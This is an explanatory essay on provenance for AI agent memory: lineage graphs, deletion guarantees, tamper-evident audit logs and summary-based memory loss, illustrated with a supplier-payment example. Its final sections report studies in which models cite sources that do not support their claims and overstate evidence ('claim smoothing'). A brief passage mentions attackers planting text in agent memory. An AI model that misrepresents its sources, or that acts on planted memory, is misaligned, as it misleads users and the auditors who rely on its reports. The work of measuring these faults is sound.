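# Uses of provenance in AI systems: audit, reproduction, correction, deletion, access control and finding causes

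## What provenance records and the questions it answers

Provenance is the record of where a piece of information came from and what people and machines did to it. The usual formal definition comes from *PROV-DM* (2013), a data model from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes the web's technical standards. Under this definition, a provenance record describes who and what helped to make, shape or pass on an object or some data, which can include people, organisations, other objects and the steps that took place. Provenance is one kind of metadata. W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) gives the example of an image's size, which is metadata but not provenance because it doesn't show where the image came from.

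Two research communities worked on provenance before W3C did. Database researchers wanted to know which table rows contributed to a given row in a query's result. Scientists who ran long chains of programs wanted to know which files each program read and wrote. *The lifecycle of provenance metadata and its associated challenges and opportunities* (Missier, 2016) describes the database records as fine-grained and the workflow records as coarse-grained, and dates the start of the search for a common model to about 2006. The search ended with the W3C standard of 2013, after several trial exchanges of records between systems.

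AI systems give the old subject a new difficulty, because some of them now write a good part of what they later read.

### An agent that reads what it wrote

An AI agent is a system that works in steps, calls tools such as a search engine or a payment service, and acts, whereas a plain chatbot only answers. Agents usually take a task, return a result and reset. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that do not reset, such as a coding assistant that remembers a repository's conventions for weeks, or a customer-support agent that carries a case across many sessions and several operators. The paper defines an agent as always-on if stored state from earlier sessions shapes its present behaviour, even if the software does not run continuously.

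The memory of such an agent is ordinary storage that holds text and usually embeddings, which are lists of numbers that software uses to compare texts by meaning. When a task comes in, the software searches the memory for items close to the task and places the best matches in the model's prompt, alongside any new input from outside. The text the model then produces may include tool calls, which are how the agent acts, and new memory items, such as a summary of a document, a preference guessed from a conversation, or a lesson from a failed attempt. The software stores the new items, and the next search can return them. After a few rounds, the model may be reading summaries of its own summaries without the original documents in the prompt.

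Ding and colleagues give examples of how this affects actions. A stored preference can set the default arguments of a tool call without anyone noticing. An agent can use a months-old summary instead of newer evidence because the search ranks it higher. Filtering the current prompt fixes neither fault, since both are in the stored data. They coded 435 works on agents of this kind and found more research on accumulating and retrieving state than on governing it, recovering it or giving it up. They describe the corpus as a map of the field and don't claim it is complete, so the imbalance is approximate.

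A source is an item in the store that the system received from outside, such as a message, a document or the result of a tool call. A derived item is one the system made from other items, such as a summary, an extracted fact or an embedding.

### A late payment

A company's agent looks after supplier accounts. Three sources reach it. From them it writes three memory items, and then it makes one payment.

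| Item | What it is | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | The contract: pay within 30 days. Only finance staff may read it. | none |
| s2 | An email from the supplier, open to all staff, with the term wrongly given as 60 days. | none |
| s3 | A note, open to all staff: the supplier's contact, Alice, is on medical leave. | none |
| m1 | A summary of the day. | s1, s2, s3 |
| m2 | A profile of the supplier. | m1 |
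| m3 | The fact "60 days". | s2 |
| a1 | A payment on day 60, which incurs a late fee. | m2, m3 |

The parents of a derived item are the items the agent wrote it from, and the parents of an action are the items the agent used for it. Arrows from each parent to its children form the lineage graph, which here has seven items and seven arrows. The graph has no loops because parents must exist before their children. When the agent revises the supplier profile, the revision becomes a new item, with the old profile among its parents.

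The closure of an item is the item together with everything derived from it, directly or through other items. To compute it, begin with the item alone, add every item that has a parent in the set, and repeat until a pass adds nothing. Starting from the note on Alice's leave, the passes add m1, then m2, then a1. Starting from the email, the first pass adds m1 and m3, and the next adds m2 and a1:

```
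closure(s3) = {s3, m1, m2, a1}
closure(s2) = {s2, m1, m2, m3, a1}
```

So the closure of a note about somebody's health includes a payment, though the note may not have affected it. The closure contains everything that an item's content could have reached, which makes it an upper bound on the item's effects. This bound holds only if the graph is complete. If the software had failed to log that the agent wrote m2 from m1, the closure of s3 would shrink to s3 and m1, and nothing in the graph would show that a record was missing.

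Each practical use of provenance comes down to a question that somebody can put to this graph.

| Use | Question |
|---|---|
| Audit | Which items and steps lie behind a1, and can an outsider confirm them? |
| Reproduction | Given m2 and m3 again, does the agent again pay on day 60? |
| Finding the cause | Which change among the ancestors of a1 would have prevented the late fee? |
| Resolving a conflict | What stands behind "30 days", what stands behind "60 days", and which should prevail? |
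| Access control | Who may read m1 and m2, given that only finance staff may read s1? |
| Correction | The email was wrong: which memories must the agent rewrite? |
| Deletion | Alice wants the note about her leave erased: which items may still hold its content? |

Audit and finding causes follow the arrows backward, from the payment to its sources, while correction, deletion and access control follow them forward, from a source to everything derived from it. The W3C primer lists several uses of provenance, including judging whether to trust information, determining rights over an object, checking that a process met its requirements and reproducing a result. The list is open-ended, but it doesn't include correction or deletion. This is probably because the primer was written with published articles and charts in mind, whereas an agent's memory keeps producing new items from old ones, so a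 mistake spreads to later items.

### Entities, activities and the unused paint

W3C describes history with three types of thing: entities, activities and agents. An entity is anything with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a car or an idea. An activity takes place over a stretch of time and acts on or with entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity. The word is broader here than in AI, since an agent can be a person or a company as well as a running program. Relations in the past tense connect the three types: an activity *used* an entity, an entity *was generated by* an activity, and one entity *was derived from* another. In the supplier example, writing m3 is an activity that used the email and generated the fact "60 days". The AI agent bears responsibility for that activity and acts on behalf of the company.

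The primer applies this vocabulary to an example in which a blogger, Betty, suspects a mistake in a newspaper's chart of crime statistics. Using the provenance record, she traces the chart back to the step that drew it, then to the figures grouped by region that it was drawn from, and then to the step that produced those figures by combining a government dataset with a list of regions. She also finds that a man called Derek carried out both steps for Chart Generators Inc. She still does not know what went wrong, but she knows which steps and data to check and whom to ask.

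A lineage graph is a simplified provenance record that keeps the entities and the derivations between them but leaves out the activities. It therefore omits the time of each step, the model that ran it and the instructions used, which all matter to anyone who wants to repeat the step.

Derivation is the hard part of the model. W3C's standard requires a chain of use and generation, but that chain isn't sufficient. There must also be some influence, and the standard leaves open how to establish it. For example, if an artist mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas, the activity used the paint and generated the painting, yet nobody would normally count the painting as derived from that paint.

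A language model processes its whole prompt, and reading the output often doesn't show which parts of the prompt affected it. The note on Alice's leave was in the prompt when the agent wrote the day summary, and the day summary was in the prompt when it wrote the supplier profile. If the profile doesn't mention Alice, the note may have had no effect on it, or may have changed it in a way that no reader can see. Designers can record everything in the prompt as a parent of the output (the sound rule) or only the items that someone judges to have contributed (the attributed rule), and both rules have drawbacks.

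### Support and influence

Derivation concerns where content came from, not whether that content was a good reason for anything. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) extends W3C's model to agents built on language models and distinguishes these two relations, which people often confuse when they talk about "the source of a decision".

An item supports a claim if its content, assumed to be true, raises the justification for the claim above a threshold the judges set in advance. A third party can decide this by reading only the item and the claim. It doesn't matter whether the agent read the item, and a citation by the agent doesn't prove support. An item influences a step if the step would have gone differently, or not happened, without it. Establishing influence normally requires removing or changing the item and rerunning the step, or tracking how information flows through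 the system.

This test gives a different result for each of the three sources in the example. The supplier's email supports the fact "60 days", even though the supplier made a mistake, because anyone who took the email as given would conclude that the term is 60 days. The contract contradicts that fact. The note on Alice's leave doesn't support any claim about payment terms, but it may well have had influence. If the agent would have written to Alice to confirm the term but didn't because of the note, then the note helped cause the late fee without justifying any part of it. In the lineage graph, all three sources have the same plain arrow into m1.

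Records of support and records of influence cannot replace each other. Wang and colleagues formally define the support view as a projection of a run's full graph that keeps the links of support, contradiction, invalidation and derivation but discards the links of influence. As a result, many different runs have the same support view. An auditor with only that view could confirm that the email backed the 60 days, but would not learn that the agent skipped a confirmation it would normally have sought. If the auditor had only the influence links, they could see what influenced the agent but not whether it should have.

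Links also differ in how they came into the record:

- Instrumented links are ones the software logs as it runs, for instance that the payment step received m2 and m3.
- Inferred links come afterwards, from a person or a model that compares the texts or reruns the step.
- Declared links are the agent's own statements about its sources, such as a citation in an answer.

The log records that the payment step received m3. According to Wang and colleagues, the claim that the payment depended on m3 is always an inference, and the claim that the email supports m3 is either an inference or a declaration. They rank declarations as weaker than log records and inferences, because a model may cite a passage it did not use, or act on a memory it never mentions. A model's written-out reasoning is also text from the model, so a link that someone takes from it is a declared link, even if the reasoning seems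 to show the computation directly.

Wang and colleagues recommend logging an agent's work at the level of steps and spending the budget on the ability to rerun steps and on a fixed protocol for the people or models who judge support. A company that wants an auditable agent will be inclined to log in finer detail, down to single tokens, the word-pieces a model reads and writes. Finer logs give more instrumented links, but logging alone can't establish links of dependence or support.

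The argument rests on definitions and depends little on the 71 works in the survey. The survey also found that none of the existing memory systems it reviewed fully supports handling conflicting memories or checking memories against evidence. That finding deserves more caution than the argument, because the ratings are the survey's own, with no independent second coder.

### Joint and alternative parents

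The payment has two parents in the lineage graph, the supplier profile and the fact "60 days". The graph does not show whether the agent needed both or would have paid on day 60 with either one alone.

*Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) distinguishes why-provenance, the source data that influenced the existence of a result, from where-provenance, the location the data came from. The paper was concerned with scientific databases, where judging an entry's accuracy depends on knowing how it got there. For the "60 days" in the agent's memory, the where-provenance is a single line of the email.

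*Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) showed that why-provenance and several other database calculations are special cases of one algebra, and proposed polynomials as the general form of the record. Each variable stands for a source, multiplication joins sources that a derivation needs together, and addition separates alternative derivations. Gatterbauer's lecture slides, *Principles of scalable data management*, reproduce the reading of the polynomial 2r² + rs for one row of output: the row can be derived in three ways, two of which use r twice and one of which uses r and s once each.

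Applied to the payment, with the day summary as a joint product of the three sources, the two possibilities are:

```
both needed:    a1 = m2 · m3 = (s1 · s2 · s3) · s2 = s1 · s2² · s3
either enough:  a1 = m2 + m3 =  s1 · s2 · s3 + s2
```

Both lines fit the same seven arrows, but they give different results if the note on Alice's leave is withdrawn (s3 = 0). The upper line becomes 0, so the payment loses its only derivation. The lower line becomes s2, which means the agent would have paid on day 60 based on the extracted fact alone. Withdrawing the email (s2 = 0) makes both lines 0, because every route to the payment passes through it. In the upper line, s2 is squared because the email is used twice, once through the summary and profile and once through the extracted fact. A profile that seems to confirm the fact would therefore be repeating the same email.

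The algebra extends to other questions when its variables take other values. Gatterbauer's slides include a version with access levels, in which taking the strictest level replaces multiplication and taking the least strict replaces addition. If the record behind the payment needs both parents, only finance staff may see it, because of the contract. If either parent is enough, all staff may see one of its derivations. Green and colleagues described similar practical motives when they presented the work in 2007. They were building a system in which separate databases share data, and they wanted to decide which data to trust and to carry deletions through to everything computed from the deleted rows.

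A database can compute these formulas because, as Missier explains, the meaning of a query defines the provenance of its result. When a query joins two tables, each result row depends on a row from each table, but when it merges them, a row from either is enough. Language models have no comparable rule, so whether m2 and m3 multiply or add also has to be inferred, by rerunning the payment step once without the profile and once without the fact.

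Provenance also depends on whether a system records parents for each stored item or for each claim. The day summary as a whole needs all three sources, but a single sentence in it about Alice needs only the note. A system that records parents for each item therefore treats the three sources as joint, while one that records them for each claim could separate them. Most of the stray connections in the example, including the payment in the closure of a medical note, come from treating the summary as a single item.

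### When provenance is recoverable

Answering any of these questions requires a record that someone can still follow. Provenance is recoverable when the link from a claim to its evidence exists, the evidence is still stored, and the person checking can access both. Ding and colleagues use "recoverability" differently, to mean the ability to roll back stored state and the decisions it affected. A company can have that ability without recoverable provenance. For example, a nightly backup can restore the previous day's memory without showing which email caused the problem.

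If the agent stores "60 days" with no parent, a later reader can't trace it to its source. Verification can then inspect only the surface content of the memory, as Wang and colleagues put it. Summaries are especially prone to this because the agent can include a claim without its evidence.

A link can also remain after the thing it points to is gone. The memory item holds the identifier of the supplier's email, but the mail system deletes messages after a year. A hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text, helps a little. A reader who finds another copy of the email can use the hash to confirm that the text is the same, but nobody can rebuild the email from it. Changes of version are harder to notice. The W3C primer gives the example of a reader who quotes a fact from an article that the author later alters, and it treats each version as a separate entity. Similarly, after the parties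 have amended a contract, a link to "the contract" is of little use unless it leads to the text that was in force when the agent wrote the summary.

How much of the provenance a person can check depends on who they are. A finance manager can open the contract, the email and the note. A colleague in purchasing can trace the day summary back to the contract but can't open it, so they can recover only part of the summary's provenance, even though nothing is missing from the record. An outside auditor may be able to open every item and still be unsure whether the company altered the log before handing it over.

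The pieces also tend to be stored in different places: the email on a mail server, the contract in a document archive, the payment at a bank. These fragments may be incomplete and may disagree, and Missier considers reconstructing a whole history from them one of the field's main unsolved problems. Keeping a copy of everything in one place would avoid this problem. However, Missier says a record that includes all the intermediate products of a process can grow far larger than the data whose history it holds, so somebody has to decide what to leave out.

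## Four views of what the record must contain

People who build and study AI systems disagree about what the record can leave out, largely because they want it for different purposes. Somebody who must erase the note on Alice's leave needs a record with no gaps. An accountant who asks why the agent paid late wants only the few relevant lines. The supplier disputing the fee wants a record that the company could not have edited. Alice would probably prefer that the company had never stored the note.

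### Record everything the model was shown

Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) argue for complete recording in *Forget the Lineage* because they want a guarantee about deletion. Under their sound rule, the parents of a derived item are all the items whose text was in the prompt: the new messages, the part of the earlier conversation that the software included and every memory that the search returned. The software only has to record what goes into the prompt, so the rule doesn't depend on a theory of how the model works. They connected their system to mem0, an open-source memory layer for agents, with about 140 lines of code.

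*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks agent developers for an even broader log. The log would cover inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces, including rejected plans and how retrieved information influenced decisions. Software can record all of this directly except how the information influenced decisions.

The argument for the sound rule is a short proof called the context-confinement lemma. It treats the model as a function of the prompt, the model's weights (the numbers that training fixed) and the random choices it makes while generating text:

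```
text of a derived item = W(prompt, weights, randomness)
```

The lemma also assumes that the sources are statistically independent, so that the content of one carries no information about the content of another. Take any source s. Under these assumptions, all the items outside the closure of s depend only on the other sources, the weights and the randomness. Even taken together, they carry no information about s. The proof goes through the items in the order of their creation:

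1. Sources other than s do not depend on s, by assumption.
2. Take a derived item d outside the closure of s, and suppose that no earlier item outside the closure depends on s.
3. None of d's parents is in the closure. If one were, d would derive from s through that parent and would be in the closure too.
4. So all of d's parents are outside the closure. They are also earlier than d, so by step 2 they do not depend on s.
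5. Under the sound rule, the prompt contained the text of those parents and of no other item. The prompt therefore does not depend on s, and neither does the text that the model wrote from it.

In the supplier example, let s be the note on Alice's leave. The items outside its closure are the contract, the email and the extracted fact "60 days". The agent wrote that fact with only the email in the prompt, so it would have had the same material whatever the note said. Step 5 is the one that fails if the software leaves parents out. If the note had been in the prompt but not on the list of parents, the extracted fact could have contained a detail about Alice while appearing unrelated to her.

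Ameur and colleagues state three limits that no storage system can remove. The weights may already hold the information, for instance if the training data included a web page about Alice. Another source may repeat it, which breaks the assumption of independence. If Alice mentions her leave in a second email, the note's closure does not cover what the agent writes from that email. Finally, somebody may have copied the text out of the system before anyone asked for it to be deleted.

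The proof also takes the choice of prompt as given. Suppose a search returns the three best matches, and an old memory makes the list only because Alice's note ranked fourth. The note's text isn't in the prompt, but the prompt's contents still depend on it. A similar problem arises if the agent skips a confirmation because of the note, since a reply that never arrived cannot appear in the graph. The lemma therefore covers text that passes through prompts, but not how a source affects which text the software selects or which steps the agent takes.

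The sound rule's main drawback is that it gives each derived item many parents. Ameur and colleagues replayed long two-person conversations from a public benchmark. After each session, a small model wrote a summary and some facts while also reading earlier memories. On average, a derived item had 24.8 parents and traced back to 167 source messages. These counts depend heavily on the memory's design. On two of the conversations, the average fell from 126 source messages to 3.8 when the model wrote from four messages at a time and read no earlier memories. A designer can therefore keep the rule and shrink the graph by giving the model less to read.

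### Record what contributed

A list of 167 messages does little to help a reader learn why an agent believes something. The attributed rule keeps only the items that some method classifies as having contributed. Ameur and colleagues tested a deliberately simple method, which picks the three items in the prompt whose embeddings are closest to that of the new text.

Suppose the supplier profile contains the line "payment due in 60 days". Under the sound rule, its ancestors include the contract, the email and the note. They would be the same if the profile had correctly given the term as 30 days. The list depends only on the model's input, so a reader cannot use it to tell a justified claim from an unjustified one. The reader needs a link from this line to the line in the email, and another, marked as a contradiction, to the contract.

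*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, 2026) presents an interface of this kind for researchers who question a language model about scholarly papers. The software splits both the answer and the papers into claims and evidence, then matches them, so the reader can see which claims have support, which don't, and what the answer omitted. Omissions matter in the supplier example too, because leaving "30 days" out of the profile is as much a fault as including "60 days".

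In Martin-Boyle's test, 26 researchers did two editing tasks using PaperTrail and a baseline interface. They trusted the model less when they used PaperTrail, but they still relied on the model's edits because this spared them a demanding task. The study was small, but it suggests that showing people the evidence for each claim won't necessarily make them check it.

*ContextCite* (2024) finds links by experiment. It deletes sentences from the prompt, measures how the deletions change the model's probability of producing a given statement, and fits a linear model that assigns each sentence a score. The score measures influence, while PaperTrail's content matching is closer to measuring support. The two can differ. If a model learned a fact in training, deleting the sentence that states it may not change the probability, so the sentence gets a low score even though it supports the statement.

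Indirect links cause another problem. *ContextCite* gives the example of a model that first writes that a man was born in 1990 and then that he is 34. The method would probably trace the birth year to the prompt, but it might find no source for the age, because the model worked that out from its own previous sentence. An agent that writes profiles from summaries creates such links all the time.

In Wang and colleagues' evidence view, a "candidate" link shows that content flowed from an item to a claim, but nobody has yet recorded whether the item supports or invalidates the claim. The link means only that the item may have contributed. They also distinguish cases where a claim derives from an item that does not support it. For example, if the profile stated that Alice had approved the 60 days, a reader could trace both halves of the sentence to real sources, although no source supports the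 whole.

The attributed rule gives no guarantee comparable to the lemma's. Ameur and colleagues point out that a fact can contain a detail copied from an item that the method did not select. They conclude that an operator who uses this rule should not claim to have erased derived data.

### Protect the record from its keeper

Both rules depend on a record that hasn't been falsified. Suppose the company refuses to pay the late fee because the supplier's email gave the term as 60 days. The supplier has good reason to doubt a log that the company wrote, stored and could have edited.

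Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditable Agents* that no agent system can be accountable unless it is auditable. A system is auditable, in their sense, if it produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to decide whether it complied with a policy and who was responsible. The record must contain the actions that matter, their context (such as retries and approvals) and the fields that a policy check needs, and it must identify the chain of responsibility. It must also resist undetected alteration. They treat this requirement as the foundation, because an auditor can't rely on a log that its keeper could have rewritten.

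If a policy requires a person to approve each payment but the log has no field for approvals, an auditor cannot tell whether the company followed the policy, and logging more events without that field would not help.

Nian and colleagues grade protection on four levels: none, logs that allow only additions, logs that link entries by hashes, and signed entries that a third party can verify without relying on the original system. Only two of the approaches they surveyed had any tamper-evidence. Wang and colleagues also found that few systems report it.

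*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) argues that the record should cover people's decisions as well as software events. In one of its scenarios, a bank's chatbot recommends a mortgage that the bank's underwriters later find unsuitable for the customer. To investigate, the bank needs to know which model version, prompt templates and settings were in use, and who had approved them. Many organisations would have to gather those facts from experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. The equivalent question in the supplier case is who allowed the agent to make payments without a human check.

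An unedited log can still be incomplete. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that trust in a record depends on who wrote it and who could change it, and asks for it to be compared with a record that the agent does not write. For the late payment, this could be the bank's statement. An agent's note that a person approved an action is weaker evidence than an approval stored on a separate authorisation server.

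Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, a 2026 news report on an open-source logging package, raises the same concern. A company that holds its own log can delete an embarrassing day and re-seal the rest so that the file looks consistent. The remedy is an outside witness that periodically stores the number of entries and a fingerprint of the latest one. Brian Kuan, who wrote the package, says vendors adopt such logs because the logs help close sales. He has an interest in making that claim, since he intends to fund his work with a paid witness service. He also says that most adopters so far are engineers and security researchers trying out the package.

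Nian and colleagues answer the objection about overhead with a measurement. Their checkpoint inspects each tool call before it runs and signs a record of the call. This added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. They built the checkpoint themselves and acknowledge that they have not yet demonstrated a complete audit of a deployed system.

The law is also moving towards more logging. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic logging, and Zhao gives the starting dates as 2 December 2027 for one category of system and 2 August 2028 for another. Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that even a complete and protected trail gives the order of events without showing that one caused another.

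### Keep less

These arguments give little weight to Alice, whose health one of the records describes. Her interests carry more weight under Article 5 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires organisations to limit personal data to what their purpose needs (data minimisation) and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than that purpose needs (storage limitation).

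In the supplier example, data minimisation raises the question of whether an agent that handles payments needed to know why Alice was away, since "Alice is away until May" would have been enough. Storage limitation raises the question of whether the note should be kept after she returns. Moving the note from the agent's memory to an audit log resolves neither issue, because the copy in the log is still personal data.

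Security is another reason to delete text, since an organisation cannot lose or hand over text it no longer has. Ding and colleagues describe how private memories can leak to other users or sessions when the software does not enforce limits on who may use them. Text that an attacker plants in an agent's memory can also take effect long after the attacker's session has ended. Ameur and colleagues consider stolen laptops, seized servers and legal orders to disclose data, any of which could expose everything in storage.

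Keeping a history can itself create a security risk. Ameur and colleagues read mem0's code and found that deleting a memory writes its old text into a history table. This table is a kind of provenance record, since an operator can use it to see how a memory changed, but it also gives an intruder a list of what users wanted deleted.

Full traces take time to read as well as space to store. Ojewale and colleagues expect that a system in continuous use could generate millions of records. Kuan cites the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and says it involved about 17,600 agent actions over five days. Help Net Security calculates that reading them at one action per minute would take twelve days without a break. The case is also an argument against keeping too little, because Kuan says the investigators could retrieve only some of the agent's logs.

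Supporters of audit trails concede much of this. Ojewale and colleagues write that logs should contain as little personal content as possible and favour metadata over raw text, and that logs should not be used to justify surveillance of workers or users. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that comprehensive audit records can conflict with data minimisation. They suggest redaction, encryption and selective recording, but have not established which of these would leave a record good enough for an audit.

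Short retention by a model provider has the same advantages but moves the problem to the customer. If the provider deletes prompts after a few weeks and the company kept no copy, the company may not be able to find out what the model read before it made the payment.

### Which views fit together

A company can easily combine full recording with attribution, because the attributed parents are always a subset of the sound ones. It can log everything in the prompt and mark the links that somebody has judged, then use the full list for deletion and the marked links for explanations. If it keeps the full list and the text, it can also apply a better attribution method later, but it cannot recover a parent that it never recorded.

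Tamper-evidence works with either list, but it conflicts with keeping less when the log contains personal text, because nobody can remove Alice's note from a log that can't be altered. Ojewale and colleagues describe one compromise, in which the permanent log holds hashes and redacted summaries while a separate store with stricter access holds the full text. The company can then delete the text and leave the log intact.

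Kuan's package takes a similar approach to the arguments of tool calls, but redacting them is difficult. The software looks for common formats of secrets and personal data, so it can detect a card number but not "Alice is on medical leave". A plain hash of a guessable value also hides very little, because anyone who suspects that a hashed field contains a payment term can hash "30 days", "45 days" and "60 days" and see which one matches.

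What the company keeps of the supplier's email determines what a later reader can do:

| Kept from the email (s2) | What a later reader can do |
|---|---|
| Its identifier and its arrows in the graph | Find m1, m2, m3 and a1, without learning what the email stated |
| The same, plus a hash | Confirm that a copy from the supplier is genuine |
| The same, plus a verdict that the email supports "60 days" | Learn why the company accepted the claim, but only on the company's word |
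| The full text | Judge for themselves whether the email supports the claim |

The hardest conflict is between deleting evidence early and letting outsiders check whether it supports a claim. A company could have somebody judge the evidence when the agent writes a claim, then keep the verdict and delete the text. That would explain the claim and hold less personal data, but an outside auditor would have to accept the verdict of the organisation under audit. An independent judge could examine the evidence before the company deletes it, though this would mean showing the text to one more party.

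Encryption eases the conflict between permanent records and deletion but doesn't remove it. Ameur and colleagues encrypt each item and, when somebody asks for deletion, make the keys impossible to recover, which also makes old backups of the item unreadable. The lineage graph remains readable, so an intruder could still learn that a deleted item existed and how many items the agent had derived from it.

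### Cost, accuracy, custody and time

Writing a full record seems to take little time or storage. In tests by Ameur and colleagues, their encrypted store added about 0.11 milliseconds per item, and a database of a million short synthetic items took up less than two gigabytes. An agent that reads long documents would need more space. The record probably creates more work later, when people have to read it or when a deletion request affects most of what the agent has written.

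How accurate attribution must be depends on its use. A link missed in an explanation may make the reader search further, while one missed in a deletion leaves information in the system. The attributed rule left traces of some messages that the sound rule removed. Ameur and colleagues used a crude attribution method, so better ones should miss fewer links. But even if a method finds 99 links in 100, the operator doesn't know where the missing one is, so the researchers expect better attribution to be more useful but not to provide a guarantee.

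There is also no agreement on who should hold the record. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a neutral party could run a shared ledger for several organisations. Organisations that will not share their logs could publish signed references and a few harmless fields, so that an auditor can check the connection without seeing the content. Kuan's witness needs only a count and a fingerprint. Under these arrangements, the party holding the proof need not hold the text, but somebody must still keep the text and decide who may read it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* calls for verification by "authorised parties". When several agents work together, it makes the operator of the coordinating software responsible for keeping their audit trails coherent, but that operator may be the organisation with the most to lose from an audit.

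Ojewale and colleagues ask how long to keep audit data but do not propose a period. Article 5 ties the period to the purpose of the data, which is hard to apply to audits because nobody knows in advance which payment will lead to a dispute. The company could probably justify keeping the contract and the email until the deadline for disputing the late fee. It would have a weaker case for keeping the note about Alice that long, although the note may be the only explanation of why nobody checked the payment term.

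## How claims lose their evidence

Under any of these recording policies, a company can still end up with a claim that nobody can trace. The fact "60 days" might have no parent in the agent's memory, a parent that no longer exists, or a parent that never contained a payment term. Some of these faults arise when the agent writes the claim, and others appear months later.

### Summaries written before anyone asks

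Agents summarise long histories because rereading them takes a lot of compute. Suppose an agent summarises the day from a contract, an email and a note, and the software then deletes all three to save space. The summary's links to its sources now point to items that no longer exist. If the summary reads "the supplier has agreed payment terms", the number in those terms is lost too.

*From Lossy to Verified* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attributes such losses to a "write-before-query" barrier, meaning that the agent decides what to keep before it knows what a later question will depend on. In the paper's example, an agent shortens "severe peanut allergy" to "dietary preferences" and is later asked whether a snack is safe.

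One study measured the loss of evidence by putting the same questions to memory systems that rely on summaries and to one that reads the original conversations. It counted the questions that a summary system got wrong because its summaries lacked evidence found in the original text. On LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, this happened for 14.7% to 23.3% of questions across four published memory systems. On a second benchmark, LongMemEval, the range was 16.8% to 29.6%.

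Zhu and colleagues also sorted the 378 errors that their summary-only version made on LoCoMo. In 41% of them, the retrieved summaries didn't contain the answer at all. In another 29%, the summaries had replaced the answer with something vaguer, such as "her home country" instead of "Sweden". Vague summaries are probably harder to catch because they still look relevant. Ding and colleagues warn that a summary can omit an identifier or date that a later action needs and still score well on tests of overall recall.

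### Keeping the original text underneath

TierMem, a system proposed by Zhu and colleagues, keeps both the original conversation and summaries of it. It stores the conversation in pages of about 1,000 tokens, each with a fixed identifier, and never edits them. It also writes short summaries that link to the pages behind them. To answer a question, TierMem first retrieves summaries, and a small model called the router decides whether they are enough. If they aren't, TierMem opens the linked pages, and it searches the rest of the log only if those pages aren't enough either.

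The researchers trained the router on questions that they had answered both ways. If only the answer from the original text was right, the router should have asked for that text. The results compare TierMem with its own two extremes:

| What the system reads | Accuracy, LoCoMo | Input tokens per question, LoCoMo | Seconds per question, LoCoMo | Accuracy, LongMemEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 75.5% | 260 | 1.2 | 67.8% |
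| Summaries, then original text if needed | 85.1% | 3,980 | 6.8 | 75.2% |
| Original text always | 87.3% | 7,398 | 17.2 | 80.8% |

Zhu and colleagues report that TierMem uses 54.1% fewer input tokens on LoCoMo than always reading the original text, but that figure leaves out the tokens the router reads. The reduction is about 46% when those are counted. TierMem still reads about fifteen times as much as the summary-only version. The router also missed about 28% of the LoCoMo questions that needed the original text, and the agent answered those from inadequate summaries.

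Most of the gain came from having the original text available. A version that kept the pages but searched the whole log instead of following the links reached 83.6% on LoCoMo, and using the links added 1.5 percentage points. The links helped more on questions that the router sent to the original text, raising accuracy from 77.5% to 81.7%. They also let a person check an answer, a benefit that accuracy scores don't measure.

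TierMem can also write what it finds in the log back into the summaries, with links. When the researchers ran the same questions three times, average token use fell from 3,958 to 2,419 per question, while accuracy stayed at about 85%. An agent that gets new questions each day would save fewer tokens.

### Citations that don't support the sentence

A citation puts its source next to the claim, but it is only a declared link, so the model can cite a source that doesn't support the claim.

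*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, a tool that measures how often the sources a model cites fail to support its answers. The tool gives a model common medical questions, splits each answer into statements and checks them against the sources it cites. The test covered seven models, 800 questions and about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements had no support, and nearly half of the answers were not fully supported.

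The checker was a language model. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), an article about an earlier version of the test, reports that GPT-4's verdicts matched the consensus of physicians more often than the physicians matched each other. One of its examples is a citation that a hurried reader would probably accept. A model recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current in one direction, but cited a source that discussed only biphasic devices, which send it in both.

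Newer models with better search still cite pages that do not support their claims. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions. For the commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the linked pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims that cited them.

Those percentages are probably somewhat low. The software applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, including any the citation wasn't meant to cover, and counted uncertain cases as failures. PwC, the consultancy where the researchers work, also used a model as the judge, after people had reviewed 50 to 100 of its verdicts.

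When Onweller and colleagues let models search more by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by their citations fell from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4, even though the links still worked and the pages were still relevant. The researchers suspect that the models mix up facts when they have to combine too many pages, but they tested this on only two models.

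A report can also overstate its sources even when each sentence cites them accurately. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call this smoothing, where the evidence supports part of a conclusion but not its full strength or breadth. They used one agent to search the cited documents for support and another to search for limits and contradictions. A judge then scored each conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5.

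For each of seven systems on each of four question sets, at least 22% of conclusions scored 3 or more, which the researchers count as materially misleading. The share was 25% to 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. The researchers attribute this partly to agents not reading what they cite, since GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of its cited pages. But Luna was one of the two systems that smoothed least, so failure to open cited pages can't explain most of the difference between systems.

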